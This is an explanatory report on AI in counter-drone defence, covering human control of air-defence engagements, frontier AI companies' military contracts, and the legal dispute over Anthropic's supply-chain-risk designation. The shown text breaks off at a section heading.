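# Military AI Contracts and AI in Counter-Drone Defence: Human Control, Accountability and Escalation

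## How air defence decides what to shoot, and the terms used here

Air defence means finding aircraft, missiles and rockets that threaten a place and stopping them before they reach it. Counter-drone defence (C-UAS) covers the sensors, software and weapons that detect, identify and stop uncrewed aircraft. Computers have long played a large part in this work. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the basic design of automatic air defences to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Lab invented during the Second World War. The survey counted at least 89 countries with such systems.

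More recently, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun selling to armed forces. Counter-drone defence was among the first military uses they accepted. In December 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a counter-drone partnership with the defence contractor Anduril. Such deals raise the questions of what remains for a person to decide when a drone is seconds away, and whether it matters that the software comes from a company that also makes chatbots. Both answers depend on which decisions air defence involves and which of them software already makes.

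### The chain of decisions

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in air defence a kill chain, and their lists of those steps differ. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) lists find, fix, identify, track, defeat and assess. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021), a chapter by two officers at a NATO air power centre, uses an American list in which "fix" means identify. The work is the same in both: detect an object, track it, identify it, judge whether it threatens anything, choose an effector, fire, and check the result. An effector is the missile, gun, interceptor drone, laser, microwave beam or jammer that stops the target. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that defenders usually have minutes to do all of this against drones. Some systems work much faster. According to SIPRI, Britain's Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch.

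Radars, microphones, radio receivers and cameras detect objects that no sentry would notice in time, but people decide how sensitive the equipment should be. That choice is hard with drones because most air defence radars were designed to find fast, high-flying jets. A narrow speed filter can miss a small, slow drone. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, explain that widening the filter enough to catch one clutters the screen with false returns and increases the crew's workload.

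Tracking means joining successive sensor returns into one path and predicting where it leads. Software does this well when an object flies roughly as the designers expected. It may lose a drone that drops low or changes direction abruptly, and a person then has to decide what happened to the drone. In 2024 a Hezbollah drone disappeared from Israeli radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed into the sea. About half an hour later it hit a dining hall on a military base and killed four soldiers. According to Ynetnews' *This is how the Hezbollah UAV evaded detection, with fatal results*, analysts afterwards found another minute and a half of radar data that could have come from a drone or a flock of birds.

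Identification means establishing what an object is and whose it is. To establish whose it is, many systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft shows that it is friendly by replying to a radio query. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply. SIPRI adds that short-range guns seldom carry IFF. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which marks out zones where it is safe to fire. Schmidt and Pronk point out that the number of hobby drones makes identification harder in peacetime.

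Many systems use arithmetic to judge whether an object is a threat. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence, engages an object only if it is coming closer, will hit the ship if it holds its course, and is moving at a speed within set limits. The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. When several objects qualify, software ranks them, usually with the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, estimates where each rocket will land and whether that spot is worth using an interceptor to protect.

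When software doesn't assess possible threats, people have to, and they can fail to do so. On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, a small American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. According to the Army's investigation, obtained by The Washington Post (2025), an intelligence warning had arrived about 90 minutes earlier. About four minutes before impact an unknown object appeared on the radar, but the watch team was following a friendly drone that was landing, and nobody assessed the new object as a threat. The base had electronic equipment for disrupting a drone but no weapon that could shoot one down, so the most valuable decision the crew could have made was to order everyone to take cover. The base's radars did not distinguish drones from other objects, and radars that did might have helped. But investigators also found exhaustion, poor training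 and confusion about who was in charge, and higher commanders had refused the base both a better radar and an air defence weapon. The case is therefore weak evidence for automation, but better evidence that assigning a person to a step does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement.

The choice of effector depends on range, cost and what is behind the target. Schmidt and Pronk warn against firing multimillion-dollar missiles at cheap drones, which an enemy may send to deplete the defender's stocks. Software can recommend an effector for each target or assign one itself. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *For Counter UAS, Layered Defense is the Best Option*, a manufacturer's representative said the operator is, for now, generally the slowest part of the chain. That is probably true, but a company developing faster software would be expected to think so.

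In the NATO scheme, before anyone fires, an authorised officer must confirm the identification and approve the attack under the law and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a unit may use force. NATO units can work in centralised, decentralised or "autonomous" mode. "Autonomous" here means that the unit decides without asking higher command, not that the machine decides. Smaller drones leave less time to ask, so the decision is more likely to fall to the unit on the spot.

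An engagement is an attack on one target, whether by firing at it or by other means. Most air defences have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself at whatever meets its criteria. Afterwards, sensors and crew check whether the target is gone. This check may lead to an all-clear, a second shot or, if neither is possible, a warning to the people below.

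### Automation and autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy broadly as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, distinguish autonomy from automation. Automation means running through a fixed sequence of actions, as a toaster does when it heats for the set time and stops, whatever is in it. Autonomy means that sensor readings determine what the machine does next, as when a robot vacuum cleaner meets a chair leg and turns. Neither takes much intelligence, and the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A Phalanx, for example, follows a rigid routine, but when and where it fires depends on its radar.

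It is more useful to ask which task a machine performs alone. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a toaster and a land mine both work without supervision and use a simple mechanical switch, yet pose radically different risks. Whether a machine uses AI is a separate question, a distinction DiNapoli (2026) also insists on in *The End of the Loop*. A land mine acts on its own without AI, while a program that labels photographs for an analyst may be excellent AI but have no power to act.

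Money and politics influence these definitions. Bode and Watts cite evidence given to a House of Lords committee that defence companies emphasise their products' autonomy in marketing but downplay it before the United Nations.

### In, on and out of the loop

Descriptions of a person's role in this process usually refer to a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves the engagement. In manual mode, for example, a Patriot missile battery's computer presents a target, and the battery cannot fire until an operator approves.

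With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx in automatic mode is the standard example. The main argument for this mode is the saturation attack, in which there are more incoming objects than the defence can handle one by one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, explained in a March 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator can switch the algorithm on when too many missiles are coming at a ship.

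When a human is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and no person can step in. Israel's Harpy, a drone that carries a warhead, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives on enemy radars. The crew that launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

The practical difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop is that if the operator is distracted and does nothing, the first system does not fire, while the second keeps firing. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call these management by consent and management by exception, respectively. They favour consent wherever time allows, because an operator who must act stays engaged and is less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another weakness of supervision by exception, which Scharre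 and Horowitz concede, is that engagements can be too quick for the operator to prevent a wrong one, so the operator can only halt those that would follow.

Speed can also make human approval less meaningful. Bode and Watts describe a person who only approves targets picked by software as on the loop rather than in it, whereas SIPRI and most other writers count any required approval as in the loop. Bode and Watts's classification is unusual, but their reason for it is sound. When the system works at machine speed, the approval becomes a time-limited veto, because the operator has only a few seconds to object and little basis for doing so.

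Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and fire at it too quickly for a person to veto the shot. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, that distance falls to about 10 metres. Scharre and Horowitz classify these systems as "on the loop" because the crew can switch them off, but nobody supervises the individual engagements.

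In *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024), DiNapoli argues that the concept of a human in the loop suited simple, linear systems and has outlived its usefulness. His example is the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. A human is in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to release the missile, but not if it covers only the missile's choice of course. The concept still works, however, if one specifies which decision the loop covers, and in air defence that is nearly always the decision to fire. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that Pentagon policy does not contain.

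### Three kinds of software

Much of the confusion about "AI in air defence" comes from using one word for three quite different things.

The oldest method uses fixed rules and trajectory calculation. Examples are the three Phalanx tests and Iron Dome's estimate of where a rocket will fall. Engineers write the rules, the same input gives the same output, and a tester can check the limits one at a time. Horowitz calls this good old-fashioned AI, though many programmers would not call it AI. Its typical error is to treat an object as a threat because it meets every criterion, when it is not one.

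A trained classifier is software that has learned from labelled examples, rather than written rules, to sort images, sounds or radar and radio signals into categories such as bird and drone. Its accuracy depends on those examples, and it may mislabel a drone unlike any of them. Fixed rules, however, cope badly with the clutter that hides small drones. Watling and Bronk rate software for detection and classification as highly as hardware, and think most of the signature data for it already exists in Ukraine. An analyst at DroneShield, which sells such products, told Inside Unmanned Systems' *C-UAS* that AI classification is now part of the core decision loop. Classifiers can also be built into the weapon itself. Horowitz describes a munition that flies to an area, compares its camera images with what it has learned about Russian tanks, and attacks when it finds a match.

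Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of text to produce more of it, and can summarise reports, answer questions, write code and draft plans. In the Schneider interview, Horowitz held that they were not ready to run autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them that way. He gave two reasons: it is hard to know how to test a language model for a task where errors kill, and a model that runs in a distant data centre cannot steer a weapon that has lost its data link. The testing problem applies to any weapon. The data-link argument fits a munition deep in enemy territory much better than a gun on an airbase, which is close to its crew and may well have a reliable connection. Models have also improved quickly since March 2026, so his judgement that they were not ready may not last.

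A company's name is a poor guide to the kind of software it supplies. A chatbot maker can train a drone classifier, and its engineers can write trajectory code. It matters more which kind of software does each step and whether a person can still correct it. Horowitz worries less about the weapon than about senior commanders trusting an AI-generated picture of the battlefield too much.

### Why objects get more latitude than people

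Most opponents of autonomous weapons object much less to machines that shoot down rockets. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that the Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, the Goalkeeper, have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty, said in 2020 that such systems seemed to fall within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. This standard, proposed in talks on autonomous weapons, requires that a person understand and be able to judge a use of force.

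The moral intuition for treating air defences leniently is that the people under a falling rocket have a right to life and the rocket does not. If the software wrongly fires at a bird, usually only an interceptor is lost. Scharre and Horowitz make a similar case, noting that these defences protect occupied bases and vehicles and target only objects. But the objects they list are "missiles, rockets or aircraft", and an aircraft may have people in it. Bode and Watts reject the leniency on broader grounds, arguing that through decades of using air defences, armed forces have learned to accept a smaller and smaller human role in the decision to fire.

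## How AI developers came to hold defence contracts

The lenient view of weapons that shoot only at objects may help explain why OpenAI's public move into weapons work began with counter-drone defence. OpenAI had promised to stay out of war, but it could present this work as saving soldiers' lives.

### Three companies change their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The company then deleted the phrase without announcing it. It kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or injure people, so armed forces could now be customers, but only for other uses.

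In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. Staff opposition had continued, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* mentions a protest letter that employees of Google's DeepMind laboratory signed in the summer of 2024.

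Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It reached those customers largely through integrators, which are contractors that build another company's AI model into a military system. In November 2024 it agreed with Palantir, one of these integrators, to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

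The companies usually attribute these changes to the race with China, while their critics attribute them to the size of the Pentagon's budget. Both motives fit the timing, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

### The OpenAI and Anduril partnership

OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on 4 December 2024. ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* reprints the full statement. The companies said they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and counter-drone operations. They would then "explore" how such models could combine urgent data faster, reduce operators' workload and give them a clearer picture of what was happening. The models would work with Lattice, Anduril's software platform. An Anduril spokesperson told the trade publication Defense One that the models would help operators assess drone threats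 "more quickly and accurately".

In that description, the models identify and assess threats, and a person acts on the result. But the companies also said they wanted to improve counter-drone systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond" in real time, and they didn't say which parts of the response they meant. Their list of aerial threats also included older crewed aircraft, for which the case for leniency is weaker.

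The companies did not name the model they would use, a military customer or a delivery date, and they did not say who would authorise an engagement. They promised "robust oversight" without describing it. Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* reported that they also disclosed no financial terms. Its reporter inferred that the deal might be connected to a $100 million Pentagon contract Anduril had recently won for combining battlefield data. The Department of Defense had already been experimenting with Lattice in the Pacific and the Middle East, but no OpenAI component had been announced for that work.

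It is also unclear what kind of software the partners had in mind. Training on drone data could produce a classifier or adapt a language model to summarise a classifier's output. The spokesperson's remarks to Defense One suggest the second, because they were about using a large language model to make data usable for operators and analysts. Software that only writes summaries would not fire weapons, but its summaries could contribute to a wrong or missed engagement by leaving out an important track.

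Since then, neither company appears to have published test results or named a site where the combined system is in use. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that a frontier AI developer's model runs in a fielded counter-drone system. Because of military secrecy, this lack of evidence is less telling than it would be for a commercial product, and the partners may have built something they do not discuss. The announcement shows only that the two companies intended to find out whether OpenAI could help to shoot down drones, though it is often treated as proof that OpenAI already does so.

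### The agreements of July 2025

Much more is known about a set of agreements that were not specifically about drones. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The official announcements were vague, but in September 2026 The Intercept published an account of more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

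The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. Under the agreements, the department could give them test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on what their current and upcoming models could do, and join it in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and run seminars on using it responsibly.

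This is a closer relationship than selling software licences. A supplier that advises on strategy helps to shape demand for its own products, and a supplier with access to operational threat data can train models that its rivals cannot easily match. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work. Her objection is strong when applied to judging risk but weaker when applied to forecasting, because the developers know things about unreleased models that an outsider would have to learn from them.

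All four agreements mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, argued that the companies had contracted to build autonomous systems for the military long before they spoke of "firm red lines" (uses they say they will not allow, whatever the customer wants) against autonomous weapons. The agreements do make it hard to see the developers as distant suppliers. But "autonomous systems" could mean a supply truck, a surveillance drone or a program that patches computers, and the published wording is about improving models for such areas. It does not establish that any of the four agreed to build a weapon that picks its own targets.

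Later amendments added further products to the list, and the government blacked out their descriptions. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region of the world. The government completely redacted another section of the amendment, headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for documents on those companies' classified work, so the section may appear in papers the government has not yet released.

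Two other documents in the release contain a request that OpenAI's model rarely refuse military instructions. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

### The drone-swarm contest

OpenAI is also reportedly involved in a project much closer to weapons. In January 2026 the Department of Defense opened a $100 million prize contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that defence companies selected for the contest had included OpenAI's technology in their bids. According to the report, the model would turn spoken orders into digital instructions, but would not steer the drones, control their weapons or have authority over targets.

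Despite this division, a language model that never controls a weapon could still send armed drones to the wrong place by mistranslating an order. The risk depends largely on whether someone checks the instructions before the drones carry them out. OpenAI said that its partners had chosen one of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a model can run on a computer in the field, which resolves Horowitz's objection about lost data links, but the developer then has little or no view of what the customer does.

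### The break with Anthropic

Of the four companies, Anthropic was the most established in classified work. Judge Rita Lin recounted its history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. The Department of Defense granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's two bans were in force throughout, and the department did not treat them as a security problem.

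In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made similar language mandatory for the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

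Two episodes soured the talks. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. If that is what they meant, his alarm is understandable, because an air defence crew with seconds to act has no time to call a vendor. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and she treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions.

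The other episode followed the American operation of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court in Washington, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an executive's question about such an operation made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The government's file does not show whether the executive was asking about ethics, law or whether Claude could do the task.

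On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that national security depends on it.

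Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. His stated reason was that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights.

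The contractor ban threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of an agreement worth at most $200 million. The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, because many of its commercial customers also work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified networks on the same day, 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI maintains that the agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Those terms sound much like the ones the department had just rejected from Anthropic. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo to his employees. Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements for classified networks, so by the spring all three of Anthropic's competitors from the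 previous July had one.

The two sides stayed in contact despite the quarrel. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

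The older law, section 3252 of the military procurement code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. In California, Anthropic challenged the designation under this law, together with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

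Lin's reasoning depended heavily on how the department receives the model. The evidence showed that Anthropic supplies a finished version, which does not change by itself, and that the company cannot then alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

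The second designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

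The 2018 law is broader. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority read this as not requiring a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He answered the argument about finished versions by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and that the department cannot keep using an old model for ever.

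Both descriptions of the technology are right. A finished model installed at an airbase would not stop working because its developer's executives disapproved of a battle. But a military that wants each new version does depend on its supplier's choices, and testing may not uncover all of them. The majority's argument has a weakness, which is that it applies equally well to every AI developer. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's and Google's models are black boxes too, and Anthropic differed from those companies in that it had refused a contract term.

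Judge Karen Henderson centred her dissent on this point. She argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" implies deception, and that openly refusing to sell for certain uses is the opposite. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority replied that once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could break with Anthropic completely, without having to examine every contractor's use of Claude.

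The difference between the laws explains much of the split, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But it does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic's criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting an essential term, not for its views on AI safety. They reached these opposite conclusions about largely the same dispute, although they were judging different measures and Lin had more evidence of motive because her case included the two angry public announcements.

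Both rulings are in effect for now. The appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of the Department of Defense's supply chain, while Lin's order blocks Trump's wider directive to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with contractors.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that such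 a reversal would not be unusual.

In California, the government planned to appeal against the August judgment, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that the government's earlier appeal, against Lin's March order, was still open before the Ninth Circuit in October. The Ninth Circuit had put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

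### Moving classified work off Claude

Replacing Claude took longer than the February announcements implied. In March, after Hegseth's ban, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". The military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

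A strike on the first day of that war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding about deployed models. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model, and so cannot sabotage an operation, also cannot check whether the military is respecting the company's red lines.

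*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Michael's estimate that by September the department had transferred about 90 per cent of the work, with the rest due by the end of that month. The transfer of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine battlefield data, had finished months earlier. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake whatever one thought of Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes so often. This is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the department excluded Anthropic.

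He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, though he was hardly a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features in the department's platform, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

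These reports concern intelligence, planning and office work, and none mentions counter-drone defence. The best-documented military use of frontier models therefore does not involve directly firing weapons.

### Developers outside the United States

European developers have also moved into defence work, with less public conflict. In February 2025 the French company Mistral and Helsing, a German firm that makes military software and drones, announced that they would jointly develop vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce instructions for a machine. Such a model could in principle connect a chatbot's technology to a drone's controls more directly than anything OpenAI and Anduril described. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. This reduces dependence on foreign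 suppliers, which the Anthropic dispute has probably made American allies more worried about. Some armed forces may not need a contract to use a developer's model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download, to gather and process intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it.

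## What AI does in counter-drone defence

Defence contractors, not frontier AI developers, supply most of the AI in working counter-drone systems, and much of it does narrow jobs such as telling a drone from a bird. In the United States the central product is Lattice, the Anduril software that OpenAI's models were supposed to work with. In March 2026 Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Army-led body that coordinates counter-drone work across the Department of Defense, chose Lattice as its common command-and-control system. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said testing had shown the need for a common system and a visit to Ukraine had confirmed it (DefenseScoop, 2026).

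### One drone's path through Lattice

Suppose a small drone is flying towards an airbase that uses Anduril's Lattice software. Anduril does not publish the details of the software, so parts of this account are based on how such systems usually work.

Several sensors pick up the drone, and each has its own weakness. A radar measures distance well but direction less precisely, while a camera does the reverse. A radio receiver can often recognise a drone's model from the signals it exchanges with its pilot, but it cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route without transmitting. The software combines the sensors' reports using fixed rules based on geometry and statistics. It converts the reports to a common map and clock, predicts where each known object should be by now, and adds a new report to an object's track if the report falls close enough to the prediction. Then it weights each sensor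 by its accuracy. If a radar measures direction to within one degree, its sideways error at two kilometres is about 35 metres. A camera accurate to a twentieth of a degree reduces that to about two metres.

Getting equipment from different companies to share data at all is harder in practice. Lattice takes in data from Anduril's sensors, which the trade publication Army Recognition lists as Spark and Spyglass, but bases also own radars and cameras from many other makers. At Falcon Peak 26.2, a US Northern Command exercise in Arizona in September 2026, at least 20 vendors had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice, as Vincent (2026) reported in *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*.

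The system then uses trained classifiers to identify the object. A classifier gives each object a score, and people decide beforehand how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Setting this threshold is difficult because birds far outnumber drones. If a thousand birds and one drone pass a base in a day, and the classifier mistakes 1 per cent of the birds for drones, the crew gets about ten false alarms for one real drone. Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of drone, not its owner, since a smuggler and a hobbyist may fly the same model. The system relies on IFF and filed flight plans to establish ownership.

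Software can rank threats with a simple calculation, dividing each drone's distance by its closing speed to get the seconds until it arrives. It can then adjust the order for the type of drone and what lies in its path.

When software pairs targets with effectors, the best choice for one drone may be wrong for the group. The standard method gives a value V to whatever each drone threatens. If each interceptor has a chance p of hitting, and the defence fires x of them at one drone, the expected loss from that drone is V(1 − p)^x. Suppose the defence has two interceptors that each hit 60 per cent of the time, and faces two drones, one heading for a fuel depot worth 5 and the other for a shed worth 1. Firing one interceptor at each drone gives an expected loss of 2.4. Firing both at the drone heading for the depot gives 1.8, so the software would let the other drone through. If the shed were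 worth 3, firing one at each would be better, with an expected loss of 3.2 instead of 3.8. Somebody has to enter these values before the attack, and in effect makes part of the decision to fire by doing so.

What happens after a drone is detected depends on the system's settings. In a British base-protection project, according to Janes, Anduril's Lattice software detects, classifies and tracks objects by itself, then alerts the operators and presents options for engagement, which leaves a human in the loop. Anduril says the version it is building for the US Army "automates fire control" and lets one operator manage several threats at once. Fire control can mean only calculating where to aim and when to launch, or it can include the decision to shoot.

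If the chosen effector is an interceptor drone, such as Anduril's Anvil, which rams its target, ground radar guides it for most of the flight. Its own camera takes over near the target. An onboard classifier distinguishes the drone it is chasing from the background, and the interceptor steers to keep the target at the same angle as the distance shrinks, so that the two collide.

There is little public evidence of how well the whole chain works. Anduril reported that in a seven-day trial at Yuma Proving Ground, Lattice connected to an unfamiliar sensor and effector within hours and then achieved four kills in four attempts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025). Connecting new equipment in hours is impressive if true. The four kills are weaker evidence, since a system that hit only half the time would have a 1 in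 16 chance of the same result. They also don't show how often the system would wrongly select something as a target.

### What a language model could add

None of these steps needs a language model, but one could help with several related tasks, such as summarising the night's tracks for the next shift, answering questions like "has this object been here before?", or drafting a plan for placing sensors around a new base. A crew can check this work before anyone relies on it, and a ten-second delay does no harm.

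The clearest documented use of AI is in procurement. Ross's task force uses AI agents to search its database of test results, which it calls the "tech arsenal". Ross told Vincent (*How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, 2026) that he can ask in plain English for a radar that detects the smallest classes of drone between one and four kilometres away and costs no more than $15,000. The tool then ranks everything the military has tested in the past ten years. He did not name the model, but a tool that answers such questions is almost certainly built on a language model. Ross added that the tool is only as good as its data. The military published common test standards only in 2026, so a ranking that covers ten years will mix results that are hard to compare.

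Language models are poorly suited to split-second fire control. Current ones could probably do the calculations, but ordinary code on a cheap computer does them in a fraction of a millisecond and more predictably. A language model takes longer, by an amount that varies with the length of its answer, and a slight change in the wording of its input may change the result. Running the model on a computer at the base would not solve either problem. The best argument for using one in firing decisions is that a general model trained on millions of images might recognise an unusual object that a narrow classifier was not trained to identify. Even then, the model could send its assessment to the operator without controlling the weapon.

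### How many drones one operator can handle

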